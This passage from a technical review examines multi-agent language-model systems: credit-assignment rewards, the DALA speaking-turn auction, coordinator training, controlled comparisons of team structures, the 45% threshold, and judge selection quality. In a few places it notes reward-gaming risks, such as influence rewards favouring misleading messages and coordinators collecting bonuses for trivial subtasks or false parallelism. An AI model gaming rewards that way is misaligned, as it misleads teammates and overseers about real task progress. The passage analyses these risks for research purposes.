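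Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not eliminate it, so Zhang and colleagues added a reward for influence. They estimated influence by grouping similar steps from different attempts and averaging how much each affected the next step. They also let the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again, and rewarded restarts that helped. The complete method scored 78.4. However, rewarding influence can reward misleading messages, since they can affect the next step as much as helpful ones. A difference reward avoids this by measuring the effect on the final result.

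### An auction for speaking turns

Instead of dividing credit after the work is done, a coordinator can make agents compete for the right to speak. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Communication*, built an auction of this kind called DALA. Each round has five steps:

1. Each agent drafts a message.
2. A trained network predicts the reward that the team will eventually get if the agent sends it.
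3. The system compares this prediction with the others in the round and divides by the message's length. The result is the message's value density, *ρ_i = (v_i − average v) / (standard deviation of v · L_i)*, where *v_i* is the predicted reward and *L_i* the length in tokens.
4. The agent bids its value density, or zero if the density is negative.
5. A central auctioneer selects the messages with the highest total bid that fit into the round's token budget, and assigns each winner a pivot charge.

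Suppose three messages have predicted rewards of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.30, and the first two are 200 and 50 tokens long. Their bids are about 0.0046 and 0.0093, and the third message's bid is zero. With a budget of 220 tokens, only one of the first two fits, and the auctioneer picks the second although the first has the higher predicted reward. Length counts against a message twice, once in its bid and once in the budget. Bids also depend on how a message's predicted reward compares with the others, so if all the predicted rewards were equal, every bid would be zero and no message would be sent.

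Agent *i*'s reward in training is

*r_i = α · Δ − β · p_i*

where *Δ* is the team's progress in that round, which is the same for every agent, *p_i* is the charge if the agent won, and *α* and *β* are weights. The network that predicts a message's value learns separately, by comparing its predictions with the rewards that followed.

Fan and colleagues state that truthful bidding is each agent's dominant strategy, but they report no test of overbidding. A formula computes the bids, so the agents in their experiments could not bid falsely. If they could, the shared reward would change the usual argument for truthful bidding. Suppose two equally long messages compete for one place, and rewards, bids and charges are all in the same units. An agent's message would add 0.70 to the team's progress and its rival's would add 0.65. In the usual argument, the agent would face a pivot charge of 0.65,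 so it would earn 0.05 by winning and nothing by losing. In DALA, a losing agent shares in the progress from its rival's message, so it would earn 0.65 by staying silent and only 0.05 by speaking. The agent in this example would therefore gain by underbidding, not by overbidding, because the charge subtracts the value of the rival's lost message, which the shared reward already takes into account.

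The experiments split the information for each problem among agents running on a 2023 version of GPT-4. The table compares DALA with a single agent and with AgentPrune. AgentPrune saves tokens by cutting communication links, and it was usually the most accurate of the multi-agent methods compared with DALA.

| Benchmark | Single agent | AgentPrune | DALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 82.1% | 83.9% | 84.3% |
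| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.4% | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 73.7% | 82.8% | 83.4% |
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 70.3% | 78.6% | 80.9% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 71.7% | 90.3% | 91.2% |

DALA beat the best rival by less than one percentage point on six of the seven benchmarks, so its main advantage is lower token use. On GSM8K it used 6.2 million tokens, compared with 7.5 million for AgentPrune and 22 million for a debate method. The savings on MMLU are less certain because the paper lists DALA's use as 380,000 tokens in a table but 181,000 in the text. AgentPrune used 960,000, so DALA saved either 60% or 81%.

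Most of the benefit depends on the value estimates. Replacing the learned estimates with a simple rule lowered MMLU accuracy to 75.8%, below that of a single agent. Removing the charge from the training reward lowered accuracy to 77.5% and nearly doubled average token use across MMLU and GSM8K. Charging agents for speaking therefore seems to have taught them to speak less, although the claim about truthful bids in the auction remains untested.

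### Contributing in sequence

In *Everyone Contributes!*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent free-riding without an auctioneer. Three models work one after another, and each sees either the previous model's output or all the earlier outputs. The last model's output is the team's answer. No coordinator assigns work, but an evaluator scores each contribution during training, so the rewards still depend on a central judgement of quality.

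In the form that the researchers use for their proof, agent *i*'s payoff is

*R_i = −ℓ_i + γ · (c_{i−1} / B) · c_i + (ρ / n) · C − P · [C < B]*

The first term is a deduction for the agent's effort. The second is a bonus that grows with the quality of its own contribution, *c_i*, and of its predecessor's, *c_{i−1}*. The third gives each of the *n* agents an equal share of the team's result *C*, multiplied by *ρ*. If the result falls below the threshold *B*, every agent receives the penalty *P*.

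Liang and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, the game has a unique subgame perfect equilibrium in which every agent contributes and the task succeeds. In the proof, every agent contributes the maximum. The result depends largely on the condition that an agent's share of an extra unit of quality, *ρ/n*, exceeds the agent's cost of producing that unit. In an ordinary public goods game, the share is smaller than the cost, so the theorem removes the dilemma mainly by requiring a reward large enough that each agent gains by contributing.

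The paper's numerical example does not meet this condition and has a different equilibrium. It sets *ρ* to 1.8 for three agents, so each one's share is 0.6. The first agent contributes 0.267 and the other two contribute 1. These numbers fit a cost of 1 per unit of quality, which means the second agent gains 0.6 + 1.5 · 0.267 − 1 = 0 from each unit. The first has therefore contributed just enough to make the second willing to contribute. The proof also adds up all the contributions, but in the experiments only the last output counts as the result.

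The experiments used a Qwen model and a Llama model with about 8 billion parameters each, and SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion. Training adjusted a control policy that steers how each model generates its output. When each model received only the previous model's output, the trained mechanism raised accuracy from 72% to 78% on MMLU and from 79% to 93% on GSM8K. Part of the GSM8K gain recovered accuracy lost by chaining the models, since Qwen alone scored 92% when its prompt included worked examples.

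The order of the models mattered more than the mechanism. Accuracy on GSM8K was between 61% and 72% when SmolLM2 went last, and between 90% and 96% when either larger model did. Even without a coordinator, the last agent in a sequence has the final say, and the result depends heavily on that agent's ability.

### Training the coordinator

Another way to limit the credit problem is to keep the agents fixed and train only the coordinator. *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with a system called Puppeteer. At each step, the coordinator's policy reads the current state of the task and chooses which agent to run next. Each agent combines a model, a way of reasoning (such as criticising or summarising) and a set of tools. The reward is the quality of the final answer minus a penalty for each step, which grows as the run gets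 longer.

With a pool of large models, the average score on four benchmarks rose from 0.689 before training to 0.773 after. With a pool of small models, the average barely changed, from 0.627 to 0.632, and scores fell on two benchmarks, from 0.560 to 0.540 on arithmetic with large numbers and from 0.665 to 0.627 on software development. Token use fell in almost all settings. With large models, the policy learned to stop earlier, and with small ones it learned to choose agents that used fewer tokens. The reward's penalty for computation may explain why some scores fell, because a policy can get a higher reward by giving up a little quality for a large reduction in computation.

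Moonshot trained the coordinator of its Kimi K2.5 agent swarm in a similar way. The coordinator learns when to create sub-agents and what to give them, while the sub-agents are frozen earlier versions of the model. Moonshot froze them because whether the final answer is correct doesn't show which sub-agents did good work. Training treats their outputs as information from the environment and credits only the coordinator's decisions.

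Rewarding nothing except the final answer led to what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the coordinator did the work through a single agent even though it could have used many. A bonus for creating sub-agents counters this but invites the opposite failure, false parallelism, in which the coordinator starts many sub-agents without dividing the task in any meaningful way. Moonshot therefore used three rewards:

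*r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf*

The first reward is for creating sub-agents, the second is for the share of subtasks they finish, and the third is for the quality of the final result. A coordinator could earn the first two by assigning trivial subtasks, but training gradually reduces the weights on those rewards, *λ₁* and *λ₂*, to zero, after which only the final result counts.

Moonshot also limits the number of critical steps, which at each stage are the coordinator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. If the coordinator takes one step and four sub-agents take ten each, the stage counts as 11 critical steps. If one sub-agent instead takes 37 and the other three take one each, the total work is the same but the stage counts as 38. Under this limit, the coordinator benefits from dividing work evenly and gains nothing from adding sub-agents that don't shorten the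 longest job.

The swarm scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, compared with 60.6% for K2.5 as a single agent. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many items, the score rose from 72.7% to 79.0%, and the swarm reached a given level of performance 3 to 4.5 times as fast. Much of the gain on BrowseComp may come from giving each sub-agent a fresh context, since a single agent that discarded old material when its context filled up scored 74.9%. These figures all compare a swarm with one agent, so they do not show how much each reward contributed or how well an untrained coordinator would have done.

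Newer methods give coordinators more detailed feedback. *E³-Orch* (2026) compares decisions made from the same point in a task, and separately scores the result, the cost and the completeness of the plan. It had the best task performance of the methods compared on seven benchmarks. In *COLLATOR* (2026), the coordinator writes a full specification of each agent's duties, its capability level and the agents whose output it needs. Training then uses counterfactual comparisons to credit individual parts of the specification, applying the idea of a difference reward to the coordinator's own choices.

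Chenchen Zhang found no method that explicitly trained the decision of when to stop, although Puppeteer learns it indirectly because its policy can choose an agent that ends the run.

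## Controlled comparisons of centralised and decentralised teams

To measure what a coordinator contributes, researchers have to keep the model, tools and tasks the same and change only who may message whom. Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT ran the largest experiment of this kind. They compared a single agent with independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid teams, using models released in 2025 by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-5 nano to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

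The tasks came from six benchmarks: 50 questions for a junior financial analyst, 100 web searches that draw on several sites, 100 office jobs such as scheduling and email, 100 Minecraft crafting problems, 20 bugs in real software projects, and 20 command-line jobs. A team normally had three agents, not counting any coordinator. The study covers 260 configurations, each a combination of model, structure and benchmark.

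### Results on six kinds of task

The first column of numbers gives the share of tasks that a single agent completed, averaged over the models. The other columns give the change relative to that share, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% of tasks.

| Benchmark | One agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance (Finance-Agent) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
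| Web browsing (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Workplace tasks (WorkBench) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Planning (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |
| Software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Terminal tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% | −6.5% |

Kim and colleagues do not state how much decentralised teams' performance on terminal tasks differs from the single agent's, but the teams' results average 32.2% across models, which is about 6.5% lower.

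Decentralised teams did better than centralised ones on four of the six benchmarks. With each benchmark weighted equally, a single agent completed 45.5% of tasks, centralised teams 43.9% and decentralised teams 46.1%. Some gaps were tiny. On the software benchmark, where nine models attempted 20 bugs each, centralised teams fixed 91 of the 180 and decentralised teams fixed 89. The kind of task mattered far more than the choice between the two structures.

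Records of individual runs suggest why. In one finance task, a single agent searched the web for news of a merger, then looked at company filings, and spent its remaining turns following leads one at a time, without covering enough of the topic. In the centralised team, three agents worked without waiting for each other. One took the news and regulation, another the filings and a third the effect on operations, and the coordinator combined their findings.

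The Minecraft problems rarely divide like this. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks into the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. The lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's work was necessary. The team used its limited steps on messages about an almost finished task.

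The finance result is the study's best evidence for a coordinator, but the coordinator accounts for only part of the gain. Independent teams, whose agents never exchanged messages, outperformed the single agent by 57%. Most of the gain therefore came from searching in parallel. Peer discussion added nearly as much as central direction did.

### What coordination costs

A single agent took 7.2 turns per task on average, a decentralised team 26.1 and a centralised team 27.7. The centralised team's coordination overhead was therefore (27.7 − 7.2) / 7.2, or 285%. It was 263% for decentralised teams, 58% for independent teams and 515% for hybrid teams, which combine centralised and decentralised communication.

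Kim and colleagues describe the computing budgets as matched, with an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt for every structure, but other figures in their paper suggest the match was loose. Centralised teams succeeded about as often as single agents but had only 21.5 successes per unit of tokens, compared with 67.7, so they must have used roughly three times as many tokens. The step limits also differed. A single agent could take ten steps, while the three agents in a centralised team could take up to 45 between them (three each in up to five rounds), not counting the coordinator's steps. If the budgets favoured the teams, their losses on planning are more convincing than their gains on finance, which the extra computing might explain.

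A coordinator also turns into a queue as the team grows. Agents in a centralised team wait at the end of each round until the slowest one has reported and the coordinator has read everything. Adding an agent adds to the coordinator's reading but not to its capacity. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns a team of *n* agents needs,

*turns = 2.72 · (n + 0.5)^1.724*

which gives about 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten. The fit uses averages from small teams, so the figure for ten is an extrapolation. In a separate test with up to nine agents, centralised teams running Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five.

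Part of this limit comes from the task, whatever the structure. Amdahl's law, a standard result about parallel computing, gives the greatest possible speedup from *s* workers when a share *p* of the work can run in parallel:

*speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*

In theory, five agents can finish a job up to 3.6 times as fast as one agent if 90% of the work can be done in parallel, but only up to 1.2 times as fast if 20% can. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* by giving teams of up to five agents sets of twenty programming subtasks. On the most parallel sets, teams were typically about 2.2 times as fast as one agent, which is below the theoretical limit. On the most sequential sets, they gained almost no speed.

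Mieczkowski and colleagues also compared teams whose subtasks were assigned in advance with teams whose agents chose their own. The median speedup was 1.36 with assigned subtasks and 0.88 with self-chosen ones, so the typical self-organising team was slower than one agent. Self-organising agents can overwrite each other's files and spend rounds discussing who does what. Fixed assignment avoids this, but leaves the team waiting if one agent is slow. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share a job. Both results favour central assignment of work, which a simple dispatcher can provide, but neither comes from a test of an evaluator.

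Peer teams can share findings through a common store instead of sending every message to everyone. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) introduces a system in which agents publish to such a store and build on and cite one another's messages. No agent ranks the messages centrally or assigns tasks, and nothing waits for a particular agent. Performance kept improving up to 128 agents.

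If a developer can afford only some strong models, the coordinator may not be the best place for them. Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models from the same company on the web-browsing tasks. With Claude models, a weak coordinator with strong agents scored 42%, compared with 37% for a strong coordinator with weak agents. The corresponding scores were 21% and 19% for OpenAI's models and 23% and 18% for Google's. These gaps are small, and the teams with strong agents used three strong models while the teams with a strong coordinator used one. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that a capable coordinator can make up for weak agents.

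### The error figures of 17.2, 7.8 and 4.4

The study's most quoted figures are for "error amplification". With a single agent set at 1, independent teams scored 17.2, decentralised teams 7.8 and centralised teams 4.4. In a Google blog post of January 2026, Kim and colleagues described this measure as the rate at which one agent's mistake spreads to the final result, and presented the coordinator as a checkpoint that catches errors.

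These numbers cannot be ratios of failure rates. A single agent already failed on more than half of the tasks, so even a team that failed every time would have less than twice its failure rate. In the 260-configuration version, Kim and colleagues define the figure as the extra computational work that results from coordination failures, which they estimate from the tokens in the records of each run. They define a separate measure for failed tasks,

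*(1 − P_team) / (1 − P_single)*

where *P* is the share of tasks completed, and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates they list imply even smaller differences: about 1.01 for centralised teams, 0.98 for decentralised teams and 1.18 for independent teams. By that count, decentralised teams failed slightly less often than a single agent.

The figure for independent teams is hard to interpret even as a measure of extra work. Their agents exchange no messages, so they cannot pass errors to one another, and Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures among them. The aggregator never voted on or compared the three outputs, so a wrong answer went into the result alongside the right ones. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 therefore compare a team that has no selection with a team that has a reviewer. A majority vote over the same three outputs would have been a fairer comparison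 for the coordinator, since it needs no extra agent, but the study does not include one.

The rates of specific errors give better evidence that a coordinator helps. Single agents failed to use information they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams and 11.2% for decentralised ones. Contradictions occurred in 12.3% to 18.7% of cases with single agents, 9.1% with centralised teams and 11.5% with decentralised ones. Both team structures reduced numerical errors from a little over 20% to 18.3%. Misread messages and conflicting assignments, which only teams can have, occurred in 1.8% of cases with centralised teams, 3.2% with decentralised ones and 12.4% with hybrid ones.

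Centralised teams made somewhat fewer mistakes of most kinds than decentralised teams but completed slightly fewer tasks overall. A coordinator can remove a contradiction from a report without bringing the task closer to completion, and the turns it uses for checking cannot be used to do the task.

### What the regression supports

Kim and colleagues fitted one equation with 20 parameters to all 260 configurations to predict which structure suits a task. The equation estimates the success rate from the model's general capability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's success rate, and measures of coordination such as overhead and message volume.

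The equation explains about 37% of the variation among configurations left out of the fit, or 41% when capability is measured using the benchmarks themselves. A much simpler equation, with only capability, tools and number of agents, explains 36%, so the coordination measures add very little to predicting how often a system will succeed.

The equation is better at ranking structures. It picked the best one in 87% of the held-out configurations, compared with 54% for a model based on capability alone and 20% for a random choice. But those configurations came from the same benchmarks as the ones used to fit the equation. Kim and colleagues also tested it on the web-browsing tasks with three models that were not used to fit it, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. It incorrectly predicted that a hybrid team would be best for all three models, when another structure was best in each case.

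Configurations on the same benchmark resemble one another, so the 260 configurations provide far less evidence than 260 independent experiments would. Correcting for this by treating them as six groups raises the *p*-value for the claim that tasks with many tools hurt team performance most from 0.002 to 0.205, so chance could easily produce the pattern.

Two of the main terms remained significant: the single agent's success rate, and a term that combines that rate with error amplification. Kim, Gu and colleagues present the combined term as their second main effect in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the version that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2026. But they had assigned each structure one value for error amplification and used it for every model and benchmark. The effect therefore shows little more than that structures with high values,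 above all independent teams, do relatively worse where a single agent already does well. It doesn't show that errors spread from agent to agent.

### The 45% threshold

The study's best-known practical finding is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This is plausible because a team has more room to improve on an agent that fails most of the time than on one that succeeds 90% of the time, and coordination adds overhead in both cases.

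Kim and colleagues derived the number from two terms of their equation. In its units, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

*0.040 − 0.236 · P*

where *P* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero at *P* = 0.17, which they convert to a success rate of about 45%. The calculation holds overhead and message volume constant, although adding agents to a real team increases both.

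Both coefficients are uncertain. The first has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, which by itself would put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The second, which makes the benefit shrink as the single agent improves, has a *p*-value of 0.105 after the correction for groups. Kim and colleagues call saturation their most robust finding and cite a *p*-value of 0.004, but that value is for the single agent's success rate alone. This result shows that teams do well on tasks where one agent does well, which would be true even if the benefit of a team never changed.

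The threshold did better in a direct test, in which Kim and colleagues applied it to eight models on the software and terminal benchmarks. It correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 cases (94%). But in each case they compared the single agent with the best-scoring of the four team structures, whereas a developer has to choose a structure before knowing the scores.

By a count of their published results, the single agent scored below 45% in nine of the 16 cases, and the best team beat it in all nine. The centralised team beat it in only five of the nine, tied in two and lost in two, and the decentralised team had the same record. In the seven cases where the single agent scored 45% or above, the centralised team lost every time and the decentralised team lost six times. On these benchmarks, the rule was a good guide to when a team would not help but a weak guide to when a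 particular kind of team would help.

Luck can also make the rule look better than it is. Suppose one agent and a team would both solve 45% of tasks in the long run, but the single agent happens to solve 12 in a test of 20. The team will probably solve fewer, so a rule that predicts a loss whenever the single agent scores above 45% appears correct. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, simulated a test of the same size and found that the rule would match 60% of cases on average even if the benefit of a team did not depend on the single agent's score. A record of 15 out of 16 is well above that, but 16 cases with 20 tasks each cannot establish how accurate the rule is.

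In the journal version, Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule and not a universal scaling principle. That description is fair as long as developers don't treat a low score as a sufficient reason to build a team, because a model can be too weak to collaborate as well as too strong to need a team. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, consistently failed to benefit from teamwork.

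### Tests on newer models

The three later models in the web-browsing test fit the rule, and neither team structure was consistently better. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in both centralised and decentralised teams. Gemini 3 Pro scored 36% alone, 44% in a centralised team and 50% in a decentralised one. The corresponding scores for Gemini 3 Flash were 34%, 48% and 40%.

Yang and Shi tested the rule in a different setting in October 2026, following a plan they had published in advance. Their agents had to help simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company while following a written policy. In the centralised team, the coordinator planned and talked to the customer, one agent looked up and changed records, and another advised on the policy when asked. The models included Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3.5 and two small versions of GPT-5.

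The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the researchers' technical checks, and tied with it in the other. The next table gives the three combinations in which the single agent scored below 45%. The third column of numbers gives results for one agent that followed the team's routine of planning and reviewing, within the same budget.

| Model and company | One agent | Centralised team | One agent that plans and reviews | Team without a budget limit, change from one agent |
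|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, phone | 32.7% | 19.3% | 27.3% | −10.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, phone | 34.0% | 12.0% | 36.0% | +0.7 points |
| GPT-5 nano, airline | 42.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% | +1.3 points |

The rule predicts a gain in the first two rows, but the team lost by 13 and 22 points. The third case is too close to 45%, given its margin of error, to test the rule. Changing the model that played the customer turned the tie in that case into a 10-point gain, the only clear gain in the study.

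Most of the losses came from the extra writing that coordination required. The team was allowed to write four times as much as the single agent wrote in a fairly long conversation, but it often reached that limit. Conversations that ended this way account for 74% of the average loss. Every message from the customer and every report from the database agent went back to the coordinator, which had to plan before assigning the next step. A turn that used a tool therefore took at least two calls to the model, while the single agent needed one. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 91.3% to 10.7% on the phone company's tasks, and 68% of the team's conversations reached the limit.

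Yang and Shi report a serious flaw in their test. The coordinator never saw the descriptions of the database agent's tools, so it often ordered actions that did not exist or gave details in the wrong form. The database agent exactly followed only 25% of the coordinator's orders to change a record, although the plan had required 90%. In a small trial, showing the coordinator the descriptions raised this to 13 of 18 orders (72%), but the researchers did not repeat the main experiment with this change. The single agent that planned and reviewed could see the descriptions, which may explain part of its advantage.

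The results are good evidence that developers can't assume the 45% rule holds in customer service without testing it there. They are weaker evidence against centralised teams as such, and they provide little evidence about evaluators, because the coordinator did not choose among competing answers and neither of the other agents could veto an action. It is therefore not surprising that wrongful changes to records fell only slightly, from 55 to 43 in 1,950 conversations with each system. Yang and Shi also used mostly small, inexpensive models, so it is still unknown how the strongest models of late 2026 would behave.

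### Mixing the two structures

Developers can use both structures within one task. Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, had a coordinator split each problem into parts and send each part at random to one of two branches. In the centralised branch, a controller planned the work, picked agents and reviewed their results. In the decentralised branch, each agent decided whether to do the work, divide it further or pass it on. The researchers kept the model and the five agents the same, and varied the size of the parts and the probability of sending them to each branch.

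Of the 15 settings, one was purely centralised, one was purely decentralised and 13 were mixtures. In five of six tests, at least one mixture had a higher average accuracy than both pure forms. Luck alone could produce this result. If all 15 settings were equally good, a mixture would still come first 87% of the time, or in about five tests out of six. With only two or three runs of each setting, luck could have a large effect on the averages. Peng and colleagues found no single mixture that was best across different kinds of problem, so a developer would have to search for a good one for each kind.

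### One prompt against an orchestration program

The word "orchestrator" also covers programs that direct a single model through a fixed procedure. Dennis, Diamond and colleagues tested such a program in April 2026 in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*. They wrote 14-step flowcharts for booking travel and for troubleshooting the video-call software Zoom, and a 55-step flowchart for processing insurance claims.

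In one condition, each flowchart ran as a program in LangGraph, a popular framework for controlling agents. The program kept track of the current step and put only that step's instructions into the model's prompt. Where the flowchart branched, an extra call to the model chose the next step. In the other condition, the whole flowchart went into the prompt and the model worked through the steps on its own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled the conversations in both conditions, with 200 simulated customers per condition for each procedure. A judge, also a Claude model, scored each conversation out of 5 for completing the task, and a score of 3 or less counted as a failure.

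| Procedure | Failures with the program | Failures with one prompt | Model calls, program and prompt | Cost per conversation, program and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 24.0% | 11.5% | 10.8 and 8.7 | $0.077 and $0.103 |
| Zoom support | 9.0% | 0.5% | 9.4 and 6.9 | $0.054 and $0.076 |
| Insurance claims | 17.0% | 5.0% | 17.3 and 10.0 | $0.174 and $0.223 |

The program failed at least twice as often as the single prompt on every procedure. An early mistake in an insurance claim, such as misclassifying its type, led to the wrong questions and then to the wrong decision about coverage. The single prompt cost about a third more because every call included the whole flowchart. A second judge, GPT-4.1, also rated the single prompt better on task completion, accuracy and consistency, but rated the two similarly on how natural the conversations sounded.

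Dennis and colleagues attribute the gap to orchestration itself, but their comparison changed two things at once, because the program chose the next step and also hid the rest of the procedure from the model. A version that routed the conversation but let the model read the whole flowchart might have failed less often. Yang and Shi's coordinator was similarly limited when it gave orders without seeing the tools.

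Unlike the coordinator in the database task, LangGraph only determined which instructions came next. One model wrote all the replies to the customer, so LangGraph had no group of agents to coordinate and no competing findings to compare. It gave no scores and could not reject a poor answer in favour of a better one. A capable model can work out the next instructions for itself when the procedure is short enough to read, and the longest flowchart took up about 4,000 tokens, or 2% of what the model could read at once. Dennis and colleagues expect that an outside program may still help when a job needs several different models, depends on external databases, or has no procedure that anyone could write down in advance.

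## Experiments on how well one judge chooses

When a coordinator uses a judge to choose among several agents' answers to the same question, the result depends on how well the judge chooses. Collecting varied answers helps if the judge is good, but with a poor judge it mainly adds bad answers that the judge may pick.

### Selector quality and its threshold

Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, describe a judge by a single number, its selector quality *s*. A judge that picks at random has *s* = 0, and one that always picks the best answer has *s* = 1. If *M* is the average quality of a team's answers and *O* is the expected quality of its best answer, the chosen answer has an expected quality of

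*Q = s · O + (1 − s) · M*

Suppose a uniform team, made of copies of one strong model, always produces answers worth 0.70. A mixed team of different models averages only 0.60, but its best answer is worth 0.80. A judge with *s* = 0.3 gets 0.3 · 0.80 + 0.7 · 0.60 = 0.66 from the mixed team, so the uniform team is better. A judge with *s* = 0.8 gets 0.76, and the mixed team is better. The two teams are equal at

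*s\* = (U − M) / (O − M) = (0.70 − 0.60) / (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.5*

where *U* is the quality of the uniform team.

The calculation assumes that copies of one model give equally good answers, so it doesn't matter which one the judge picks. If the uniform team's best answer were worth 0.74 and its average stayed at 0.70, a better judge would help that team too, and the threshold would rise to 0.10 / 0.16, or about 0.63.

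The formula for *Q* follows directly from the definition of *s* as the share of the gap between *M* and *O* that the judge captures, though Maryanskyy and colleagues present it as a modelling assumption. The assumption that a judge has the same *s* with every team could be wrong. A judge may easily find the best of three very different answers but struggle with three similar ones, so a developer who measures *s* on one team can't rely on that value for another.

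### Choosing, voting and merging

To test the idea, Maryanskyy and colleagues gave teams of three agents 42 tasks, six each in coding, creative writing, ethics and policy, mathematics and logic, reasoning, science, and summarising. One mixed team consisted of Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second replaced GPT-5.4 with Claude Haiku, a much weaker and cheaper model. The uniform team was three copies of Opus.

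In three of the five conditions, a panel of three other models (Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3) compared the answers in pairs and chose one. In the voting condition, each agent voted for an answer, and a random draw settled ties. In the merging condition, Sonnet read all three answers and wrote a new one that combined them.

The panel then compared each team's final answer with one from Opus working alone. A tie counts as half a win, so a win rate of 0.5 means the team did no better than Opus. The last column of the table gives the win rates from two judges that had not taken part in any choice.

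| Team | How it settled on an answer | Win rate, original panel | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, Gemini, Haiku | Panel chose | 0.929 | 0.726 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini | Panel chose | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Three copies of Opus | Panel chose | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini | Agents voted | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini | Sonnet merged the answers | 0.179 | 0.312 |

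The voting condition compares a separate judge with a vote over the same kind of answers, which Kim and colleagues' study of team structures did not do. The judge did better. Voting may have failed because models tend to favour their own answers. If each of the three agents votes for its own answer, every answer gets one vote and the winner is drawn at random, so *s* is zero.

But if voting amounts to a random choice, its win rate of 0.496 is also an estimate of the mixed team's average quality, which is about the same as that of Opus alone. The threshold would then be close to zero, and almost any judge would make the mixed team worthwhile. The experiment therefore doesn't demonstrate the model's most interesting prediction, that a weak judge makes a mixed team worse than a uniform one. In a pilot with eight tasks, Maryanskyy and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.57, but they have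 yet to test it by making a judge gradually weaker.

Merging did far worse than the other methods. Maryanskyy and colleagues argue that it blends the best answer with weaker ones and can make the result incoherent. Their design cannot rule out a simpler explanation, that some of the loss came from using a weaker writer. Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-range model, wrote every merged answer, whereas the panel returned text written by Opus, GPT-5.4 or Gemini. Having Opus do the merging would have been a fairer test.

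Maryanskyy and colleagues also suggest that selector quality explains a disagreement in earlier work. The Mixture-of-Agents method, which merges answers from different models, beat single models in 2024, but a later study found that merging several answers from one strong model worked better. They propose that the later study's merging method fell below the threshold, while repeated rounds of refinement raised the original method above it. They call this a hypothesis, and their own test used only one round of merging.

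The team that included the weak model got the best result and cost the least. The stronger mixed team cost 2.5 times as much. By the formula, swapping a strong model for a weak one lowers the team's average, so the gain has to come from a better best answer or a better choice among the answers. The researchers favour the second explanation, that a weak answer makes the best one stand out, which would mean that *s* does depend on the team. But they hadn't planned this comparison, and the swap also removed GPT-5.4. If the panel sometimes chose a GPT-5.4 answer over a better one, removing GPT-5.4 would improve the result no matter which model replaced it.

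### When judges grade their own choices

In the original grading, the same three judges chose the team's answer and then decided whether it beat the baseline. This is circular, and the effect can be large. Suppose the team's three answers and the baseline are all equally good, but the judge rates some higher than others, perhaps because they use more headings. The judge picks the answer it rates highest of the team's three, so the team loses to the baseline only if the judge rates the baseline highest of all four, which happens one time in four. The team's win rate is then 0.75, although its answers are no better. The mixed team's reported win rate was 0.810.

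Maryanskyy and colleagues take the uniform team's win rate of only about 0.5 under the same procedure as a sign that the judges did not inflate the answers they chose. But when three answers are nearly the same, the judge has no favourite whose score it could inflate, so the uniform team's win rate would be about 0.5 whether or not the procedure was biased.

A better check was to have other models do the grading. The researchers tried three, but GPT-4o mini graded 99.6% of its 1,260 comparisons as ties, so they relied on the other two, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GLM-5. With their grades, the mixed team's lead over the uniform team shrank from 0.298 to 0.111. The advantage of choosing over voting fell from 0.313 to 0.105, and the advantage of choosing over merging fell from 0.631 to 0.299. The paper describes these drops of 53% to 67% as reductions in the win rates, but the win rates themselves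 fell by less, for example from 0.810 to 0.611.

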